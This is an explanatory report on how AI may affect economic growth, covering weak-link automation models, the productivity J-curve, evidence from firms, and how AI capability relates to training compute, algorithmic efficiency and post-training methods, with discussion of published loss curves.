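| 2 | 5.5 | 50.5 | none |

Much of the disagreement over AI and growth is about which row of this table is closest to the truth. Below 1, tasks are weak links and output has a ceiling, while at 1 or above, progress in half the tasks is enough for unlimited growth.

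*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the American economy assuming that σ is well below 1. It cites the economist Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, although that figure is for substitution between capital and labour, which is related to substitution between tasks but not the same. Within any single task, the model allows machines to replace people completely, and firms switch to machines once they become cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving quickly and the person would have improved slowly. Across the sectors studied, the paper finds that machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at the same kind of work.

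They then estimate that if machines had improved just as fast but taken over no new tasks after 1950, American private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023. As in the law firm example, faster machines add little unless they spread to more of the work. The exact percentage deserves some scepticism, because the two economists measured which tasks had become automated by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic. They also warn that the numbers in their draft may change.

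The model's growth forecasts vary widely with how quickly automation spreads. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy advance as the computer industry has, growth eventually explodes, but not until around 2060. The explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links. With no slow tasks left, s equals 1, and output per hour rises by the full factor x.

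Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but dispute how long the slow tasks will last. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti do, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), also attributes the wider disagreement largely to how seriously each camp takes bottlenecks.

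History partly supports the optimists, since people often find ways around a slow task when they have a strong reason to. Factory owners with electric motors eventually got rid of line shafts instead of looking for a faster way to maintain them. Such redesign raises the elasticity of substitution in the long run, but it is also the slow, expensive investment that delays the gains.

Weak links hold back benefits more than harms. A space shuttle needs every part to work, so a saboteur needs to break only one. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering, which might add little to growth but still help someone do great damage by hacking the financial system.

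### Evidence from firms

If computers and reorganisation are complements, a firm that invests in both should gain more than the sum of what each would bring alone. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) used detailed data on American firms and found that computers, changes in how firms organised work, and new products and services were all complements. Firms that had more of one tended to invest in the others, and the combination went with higher productivity. Firms that adopted these changes also employed more skilled workers, and computers affected the demand for labour more strongly where firms had reorganised. In an earlier version of the study, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999) report that managers believed computers had increased both the skill and the independence that their firms required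 of workers.

The study is better evidence that firms need to reorganise than of how much they gain from reorganising. Its main subject was the demand for skilled workers, and productivity was secondary. Well-run firms may also be quicker to buy computers and to reorganise, so good management may explain part of the pattern.

The best evidence on AI comes from American manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau on surveys covering 2017 and 2021, and linked them to business records for tens of thousands of manufacturers. The surveys, which predate the spread of chatbots, defined AI as systems that learn about their environment and then make predictions, recommendations or decisions, such as cameras that spot defects in finished products.

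Plants that used more AI were at first less productive. McElheran and colleagues found that a difference of one standard deviation in AI use, roughly the typical gap between a plant and the average, was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controlling for many other differences between plants. They also tried to separate cause from correlation by looking at plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had enough AI expertise, and estimated a loss of about 44% for those plants. They caution that this figure applies only to businesses on the margin of adopting, not to digitally advanced firms that would have adopted AI anyway.

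Performance improved later, mainly at younger plants. Among these plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over four years in which employment in the sector fell by 1.5%. These comparisons include only businesses that survived. The survey also did not record the year each plant adopted AI, and the performance data stop in 2022, so the data are not enough to determine when a typical plant breaks even.

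The reasons for the early losses fit the idea of complements well. Plants that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. About half of the productivity loss at older plants came from abandoning structured management practices, such as lean manufacturing, that had served them well and would have helped them use AI. But plants without AI that belonged to AI-using firms appeared to become more productive, so losses at one plant may partly enable gains at another.

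In the worked example above, the firm's total output never fell, and the dip came only from how output was counted. McElheran and colleagues attribute most of the dip they observed to real disruption. A factory whose sales fall from 100 to 97 while it does redesign work worth only 1 has lost 2. Real losses are harder to wait out than apparent ones, and they give managers a sound reason to hold off. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that only 22.8% of plants used any AI by 2021. Larger plants and those with structured management were more likely to use it, but plants that had been more productive beforehand were not. The most common reasons given for not using AI were cost and the lack of a suitable use.

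### Can the J-curve excuse any disappointing result?

A sceptic may suspect that the J-curve is unfalsifiable, since it can be used to explain rising productivity as a benefit of the technology and flat productivity as a sign that firms are still investing. *Unpacking the AI-Productivity Paradox*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, encourages this suspicion by stating that the recent slowdown "says nothing about future productivity growth".

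The J-curve equation is easier to test, because researchers can estimate each of its terms. For flat productivity to conceal a real gain from AI, firms that buy AI must also be creating valuable assets that their accounts leave out. We should then see staff moving into redesign and training, and investors valuing these firms at more than their recorded assets. If neither happens, m is close to 1 and there is no hidden gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this implication, and suggest that a technology that generates no significant intangible investment is not general-purpose.

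Intangible investment must also grow faster than the capital stock to hold down measured productivity growth. R&D comes with large intangible investments, but American firms have invested in R&D so steadily that correcting for them barely changes productivity. The equation limits how much of a growth shortfall uncounted investment can explain. To explain the shortfall in US economic growth in 2017, AI would have needed about $107 billion of uncounted investment, or $2.70 to $4.10 for each dollar of measured AI investment by companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought this plausible for 2017, but measured AI investment had been so much smaller a few years before that AI could explain little of the earlier shortfalls.

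The J-curve failed to explain at least one important case, the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004, even though hidden investment in software seemed a likely cause. In the 2018 estimates, official growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–17. With intangibles included, it fell from 2.53% to 0.85%. Including them raised growth in both periods but made the slowdown larger, because firms had been building intangible capital even more intensively during the dot-com boom.

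Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) tested the idea across countries in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applying the method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. In the United States, official figures understated growth in total factor productivity by up to 1.6 percentage points a year. The effect was much smaller in Germany, France and the United Kingdom, and Japan's curve was almost flat. Productivity was disappointing in all five countries in the 2010s, so uncounted investment explains at most a small part of the problem outside the United States.

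In some countries in that study, though, investors appeared to value an extra dollar of software or R&D at less than a dollar, the opposite of what the J-curve requires. Bounfour and colleagues treated these results as anomalies and replaced them with the average for all five countries. They report that setting the hidden investment to zero in those cases would not have changed their conclusions, which is reassuring here, but a researcher who always discards results that contradict the theory will never find out if it is wrong.

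The most direct test of the J-curve comes at the end of an investment boom. Once firms stop increasing their spending on redesign, measured productivity growth should exceed the true rate for some years. If spending on AI and the reorganisation around it levelled off, and measured productivity growth then stayed flat, the J-curve would be the wrong account of AI. The equation can't be used to predict when the boom will end, so anyone who uses the J-curve to predict a surge should state beforehand which investment figures they are watching and how long they will wait for the surge after those figures slow.

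## How closely does AI capability follow training compute?

AI developers have learned to get far more capability out of each FLOP of training compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Because of it, someone who knew the exact size of every training run could still badly misjudge how good the resulting models were. The size of the error depends on how fast efficiency grows, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of twenty.

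### Splitting the growth between compute and efficiency

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a chosen base year. If training methods have become three times as efficient since then, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, because a developer using the old methods would have needed that much compute to train an equally good model.

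Compute and efficiency multiply, so it is natural to measure each one's share of the growth by counting doublings, which amounts to comparing logarithms. If compute grows fourfold in a year, it doubles twice. If efficiency grows threefold, it doubles about 1.58 times. Effective compute then grows twelvefold, or about 3.58 doublings, and compute accounts for 2 of the 3.58, or 56%. The table keeps compute growth at fourfold a year and varies the growth in efficiency.

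| Growth in efficiency, a year | Growth in effective compute, a year | Compute's share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 67% |
| 3× | 12× | 56% |
| 6× | 24× | 44% |
| 60× | 240× | 25% |

Differences in the annual rate of efficiency growth compound quickly. A forecaster who counted only FLOP for three years would underestimate effective compute 27-fold if efficiency had tripled each year, and 216-fold if it had grown sixfold each year.

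The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5-fold a year and efficiency 2- to 6-fold. Effective compute, the product of the two, would then grow 10- to 30-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute would supply 70% of that growth at the low end of the range and 47% at the high end. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also estimates 10-fold annual growth, rounded down from 11.25, by multiplying a 1.5-fold improvement in computation per dollar, a 2.5-fold increase in spending and a 3-fold gain in efficiency.

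Researchers cannot observe effective compute directly. They infer the efficiency gain from how capable models have become, so effective compute closely matches past capability partly by construction. This match helps forecasters only if the efficiency trend from past models continues in future ones.

### How researchers measure the efficiency gain

The widest range in common use comes from *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The method behind one of the more careful estimates helps explain why the range is so wide.

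Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that

C = k · ln F + b

where C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The slope k is the gain from extra compute when the recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe.

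Estimating k requires models that share a recipe but differ in size. Enough data was available for three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points, a bit more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 points a year. A developer who kept the old recipe would have had to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, to get the same improvement, which is the source of the estimate of sixfold annual progress. The rise in b also implies that capability would have risen by about 0.3 points a year with no growth in compute, compared with an actual rise of 0.55.

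The weak point is the estimate of k, which rests on twelve models from one company. The LLaMA 2 models give a k of 0.20 and progress of 4 times a year. The LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20 times, because a lower k means compute explains less of the improvement and better recipes must explain more. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1 to 50 times a year. The estimate also depends on which models are followed over time, since the most capable model at any moment may have a middling recipe and a huge budget. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the best recipes, their central estimate rose to 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

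Other researchers have held different things constant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several of their results. The table shows these results converted to annual rates.

| What stays fixed | Efficiency gain, a year | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models' performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Accuracy at classifying images | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
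| Score on a test of graduate-level science, measured by the price of running open models | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× |

The first row covers pretraining alone, while the sixfold estimate includes anything that raised benchmark scores, such as better training after pretraining. Rates of 2.7 and 6 can therefore both be right. The third row describes the cost of using a model, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and covers only a small group of models over a short time. Anyone who multiplies a growth rate for training compute by an efficiency rate needs to check which stages of training each one covers.

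The timing of progress gives a rougher check that doesn't depend on k. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, frontier capability rose by about 0.35 points a year until the spring of 2024 and by about 0.69 afterwards. For compute alone to have caused this, its annual growth would have had to jump from about 5-fold to about 25-fold, but Epoch AI estimates that it has stayed fairly steady at fivefold since 2020. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds the same break and links it to the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on artificial data that had none, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time. But growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, a separate measure, also sped up by about 40% in 2024.

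### Why the gain depends on the size of the run

All these estimates express algorithmic progress as one number, as though a better method saved the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Some methods do, but others, which researchers call scale-dependent, save little compute in small runs and a great deal in large ones.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that pretraining had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time (ablation) and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times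 as efficient as one with none, because some of the savings overlapped. Even with generous estimates from other studies for the improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain was below 100-fold.

Researchers found the likely explanation by training models of several sizes. Until 2017 the standard design for language models was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The Transformer, which replaced it, can compare all the tokens in a passage at once. Reaching a fairly easy level of loss took 7.9 times less compute with a Transformer than with an LSTM, and reaching a harder level took 29 times less.

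A gap like this widens steadily if the two designs have scaling laws with different exponents. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^−p for the old design and C^−q for the new one, where C is training compute and q is larger than p. Setting the two losses equal shows that the efficiency gain is proportional to

C^(1 − p/q)

If p is 0.08 and q is 0.10 (illustrative values), the exponent is 0.2. Each thousandfold increase in compute then multiplies the new design's advantage by about four, even without further inventions.

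Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. The better split between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found with Chinchilla cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes by 2.6. Together, these changes give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two gains grow with the size of the run, and they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 2026 revision of the work roughly halved the total from 6,930 in an earlier version. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the same eleven years of research may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give hardware in ten years.

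The extrapolation extends far beyond the largest models in these experiments, which had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the final multiple a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers well and very little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

If the finding is right, though, the shares in the first table understate compute's contribution. Suppose again that compute grows 4-fold and efficiency 3-fold in a year, but efficiency would only have doubled if runs had stayed the same size. The extra factor of 1.5 came from using existing methods at a larger scale. Crediting it to compute raises compute's share from 56% to 72%.

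The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters on each token. These models become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so that comparison shows no progress.

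AI companies probably avoid the worst of this by comparing each model with the one before it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses at their method and illustrates it with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, and reports a gain of just over 3-fold. But if it had used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the old methods could have matched the resulting model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain at constant compute. Davidson considers this bias fairly small, and suspects that rumours of tenfold annual gains at AI companies come from the first kind of calculation.

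### Better data or better models?

Scale can also make an improvement less valuable. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) asked how much of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2025 came from each of its two main sources, model recipes and data. For each year, they took a public dataset and a published recipe, which covers things like the architecture and the learning schedule. They then trained models on combinations from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

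At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two improvements were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, close to the rate Gundlach and colleagues found by a different method. The result may also help explain a previously unexplained gap: their reconstruction fell short of the earlier 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, and they had left out improvements in data because the published figures were too uncertain.

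The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025 public datasets drew on the whole web, and their makers trained separate models to select the text most likely to improve performance. Careful selection helps a small model a lot because the model can store little. A frontier model may be able to store nearly everything, which would make selection less important. It also needs far more text. If a developer filters too strictly, the model has to train on the same passages dozens of times, which works less well than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality.

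Patel and Han therefore doubt that data matters three times as much as models at the frontier. They also think a FLOP comparison undervalues research on models, because much of that research made very large runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A run of 10^19 FLOP is too small to have those problems. The largest known runs are more than ten million times larger, so although the experiment is good evidence that data deserves a large share of the credit for small models, it is weak evidence on how to divide the credit for frontier models.

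### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

The best recent evidence from the frontier is a December 2026 disclosure by Anthropic's McCandlish that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He added that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that many had used considerably less. According to IT之家, he said that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less well than outsiders expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms.

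Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of the Claude models that set records in 2026 used less than a fifth of that. The Grok figure is an outside estimate, and similar estimates for Anthropic proved too high, so the true gap could be smaller. But with efficiency growing sixfold a year, forecasters should expect a fivefold saving within a year.

Kaplan goes further in the article that Anthropic published the same day, which also contained the company's pretraining losses. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability over the past few years. He also thinks that, as research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run. That would require efficiency to keep growing quickly. If much of this growth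 depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, a developer that stopped enlarging its runs would find further gains harder to achieve.

Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, and "most" allows for the possibility that the strongest ones used more than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who had published estimates of Anthropic's compute, wrote in a comment on backslashN's post that this is likely true of the Mythos and Fable models and perhaps of Opus 5.5. Without a figure for each model, nobody outside Anthropic can plot the models' capability against their training compute or calculate how fast the company's efficiency has grown. Anthropic may also be unusual. McCandlish believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, although he acknowledges that he can't see their data.

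Outsiders can sometimes estimate how many chips a company has, but they can only guess at how it uses them, so their estimates of training compute can be wrong. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming that Anthropic used the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he now thinks that it used the equivalent of about 25,000, with 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit. An H100 performs about half as many 16-bit operations in the same time, so his new estimate is about a quarter of the old one.

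### The compute behind better algorithms

If better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, some of the progress that seems to replace compute depends on it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used in two leading open models, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

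Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments for the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and ran on single machines with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or on eight H100s. But among the innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind will take about 10^24 FLOP in 2028.

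These figures understate how much compute the research used. Papers describe the experiments that worked, and Barnett could not count those that failed. He also left out the later, larger experiments that other teams ran to check that an idea still worked at scale, along with everything companies kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might have found more efficient ways to test the same ideas.

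The Transformer is a good example of how inventing a design can take far less compute than benefiting from it. Eight chips were enough to develop it, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of its advantage appeared only in runs hundreds of times larger than all the original experiments together. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might have invented the design and never learned how good it was. It might also have discarded other ideas that look useless in small models but would have worked well in large ones.

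Kaplan says that algorithms have dominated recent progress, yet he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. One reason both can be true is that laboratories use compute to test ideas, generate synthetic training data and run reinforcement learning. The FLOP count of a finished model leaves out most of the experiments behind it. Developers also often train a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model's count can leave out the compute used to train the larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way from their efficiency estimates for this reason.

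A single training run can be a tiny part of a laboratory's work. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies disclose how they divide all their compute. In their hypothetical example, 64% goes to capabilities research and development and 19% to serving customers.

How much faster does a laboratory improve its algorithms if it has more compute for research? One model treats the speed of progress as proportional to

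labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. Doubling the compute while keeping the labour the same speeds up progress by about 37%. Doubling both doubles it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies this to an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Once Tadepalli allows for that, AI's own share falls below half. The exponents come from a simple model and nobody has measured them well, but he says the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact equation.

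A laboratory's total compute may predict its future capability better than the size of its largest run does, because total compute determines how many experiments researchers can run at once, and therefore how fast they make every later run more efficient. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) makes this argument about countries. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Parrack expects this lead to matter more as AI takes over more of the research.

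Total compute is an imperfect predictor too. Parrack also describes the American lead in research and development as only a few months, which is small for a ninefold advantage in compute. Chinese developers can learn from published methods and from the behaviour of American models, so some American discoveries soon help everyone. A country's total also includes many chips that do no AI research. To test the relationship, researchers would need to compare the compute each laboratory uses for research each year with how quickly its models improve. Companies don't publish those compute figures, so the case for total compute rests mainly on the reasoning above.

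## How much capability is added after pretraining?

Pretraining gives a language model most of its knowledge, but developers can make the model far more capable without repeating it. They can train the model with reinforcement learning or on a stronger model's output, let it compute for longer on each task, or improve the software around it. None of these changes the model's pretraining loss, and several add little to its training compute, so a forecaster who watches only those two numbers can miss large gains.

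### How the four methods work

Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well, suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check an answer or run the code. By training on many tasks, models learn to break a problem into steps, test their own work and start again after a mistake. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of environments for this training, each with its own tasks and scoring.

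Reinforcement learning uses training compute, but a developer that starts with a small amount can increase it many times over while total training compute grows by a much smaller factor. If the developer uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning only about doubles the total. Once the two are equal, another hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about fifty.

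Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". Typically the teacher writes solutions to a large set of problems and the student trains on them. Suppose the teacher has 100 billion parameters and took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, while the student has 10 billion parameters and took 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the teacher writes 5 billion tokens of solutions, generating them takes 10^21 FLOP and training the student on them takes 3 × 10^20. The total is about 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain the student. The student may pick up much of the teacher's skill on such problems, even though its own training compute barely increases.

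The other two methods leave the model unchanged. A user can give it more inference compute, through longer reasoning or more attempts. A programmer can improve the scaffold or harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps notes for it and feeds the results of its actions back to it. According to Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), pretraining supplies knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for low and high "elicitation" (the effort put into the scaffold, tools and prompts) because the same model can score quite differently depending on them.

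### What the loss curves leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models in late 2026, after Pachocki proposed loss as a basis for common limits on AI development. Outsiders can compare these losses with capability scores to see how much capability has risen while pretraining loss stayed the same.

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of training. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, since e^(−0.904) is 0.40. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to about 47%. OpenAI takes this measurement before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect that later training. Letting a model reason in writing first does not lower its loss, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*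 (2026).

The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. This index builds on the common scale that Ho and colleagues developed, and uses a statistical method called item response theory, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In its simplest form, the method assumes that a model with capability C gets a share

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

of a benchmark right, where D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known results, so two models can receive comparable scores even if they took different tests. Anthropic adapted the code of Epoch AI and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores therefore differ a little from the public ones. OpenAI's o3, for example, gets 149 from Anthropic and 147 from Epoch AI.

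| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. At the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year, that is roughly a year and a half of progress. GPT-4.5 predicted OpenAI's code better than o3 did but scored 12 points lower. Across the three Claude Sonnet models, released over eight months, scores rose about 10 points with no visible change in loss. Among newer models, an unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored 1.6 points lower.

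The table can't be used to compare the two companies' pretraining, even though it shows a far lower loss for a 2024 Claude model than for any OpenAI model. The companies test on different code, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that they also use different units. For example, if a token averages four characters, a loss of 0.9 per token is only about 0.23 per character. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) adds that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. The capability scores have a smaller comparability problem. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's as the public can use them.

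Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. But the index cannot isolate that contribution, because o3 also reasons at length before answering and so uses more inference compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, larger inference budgets and written reasoning arrived within the same few months. Progress sped up around then on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The gains may have been largest where models had room to reason and retry, or developers may not have trained for that kind of test.

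Pachocki sees the later stages as "mostly *harnessing* the intelligence" that pretraining creates. If he is right, models built on better base models should still score higher, and *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) found that they do. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear equation based on that loss and each reasoning model's release date explained 90% of the variation in capability scores.

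Among models with equally good bases, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress that loss does not capture was equal to 52% of that rate. This progress could come from any of the methods described above, including distillation from closed models. Ivanov is unsure whether this share also applies to the best closed models, where it has probably varied. At OpenAI, it must have been close to 100% between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, whose losses barely differ, and lower in 2026.

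Some of these gains may be hard to repeat. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that reinforcement learning had been growing quickly only because it was catching up with pretraining. It had almost caught up in xAI's Grok 4, the comment said, and would then be able to grow only as fast as the whole training budget. The commenter expected this catching-up to have advanced the long-term trend by less than a year. Epoch AI's public scores show no slowdown through early 2026. The frontier rose from 147 in April 2025 to 159 in March 2026, or about 13 points a year. But by then OpenAI's pretraining had started to improve again, which could have hidden a slowdown in reinforcement learning.

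### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

In their METR analysis, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is about seven times faster. The exact ratio is uncertain because there are only 13 models, and 机器之心 reports METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. Growth in capability scores did not speed up nearly as much.

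*gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, offers the fairly mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In this account, when OpenAI solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and unused computing power were put to use within months. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* gives this some support, reporting that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year research effort. But Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.5's loss is similar to GPT-4.5's, so most of the fall in loss came after GPT-5.5. The explanation therefore depends heavily on the larger training runs that gw thinks came next.

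Anthropic's progress has sped up less than OpenAI's. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Its best internal model reached 0.225 in November, a rate of 0.043 a year since April. That is only about twice as fast, and it overstates the speedup because the November model is unreleased. If a general breakthrough in pretraining, or AI's growing role in research, explained all of OpenAI's acceleration, Anthropic's progress should probably have sped up more. A backlog at OpenAI is more consistent with the difference.

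Part of the acceleration may also be a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. It also changed how it splits text into tokens between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the comparison. If the new method splits the same passage into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model would show a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, its models improved more before 2026 than the figures suggest, and the later acceleration was smaller. A base model's loss also depends on details that need not affect the finished product, such as how the developer lowers the learning rate at the end of training.

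The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from the choice of test. OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models train on more code, so they might improve on this test without improving as much at predicting other text. Mowshowitz doubts this explains the curve. Ivanov got nearly the same result for open models whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture. This weakens Ord's objection, but it could still hold for OpenAI's own models and data.

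Even a perfect measurement would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how low loss can go. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown floor among the difficulties Pachocki himself raised. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra removed 47% of the loss above the floor if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, but only 24% if it is 0.3.

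METR later suggested another reason why loss and capability scores moved so differently. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to a METR research note of 5 December described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, an older model with a weaker base might partly compensate by reasoning at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

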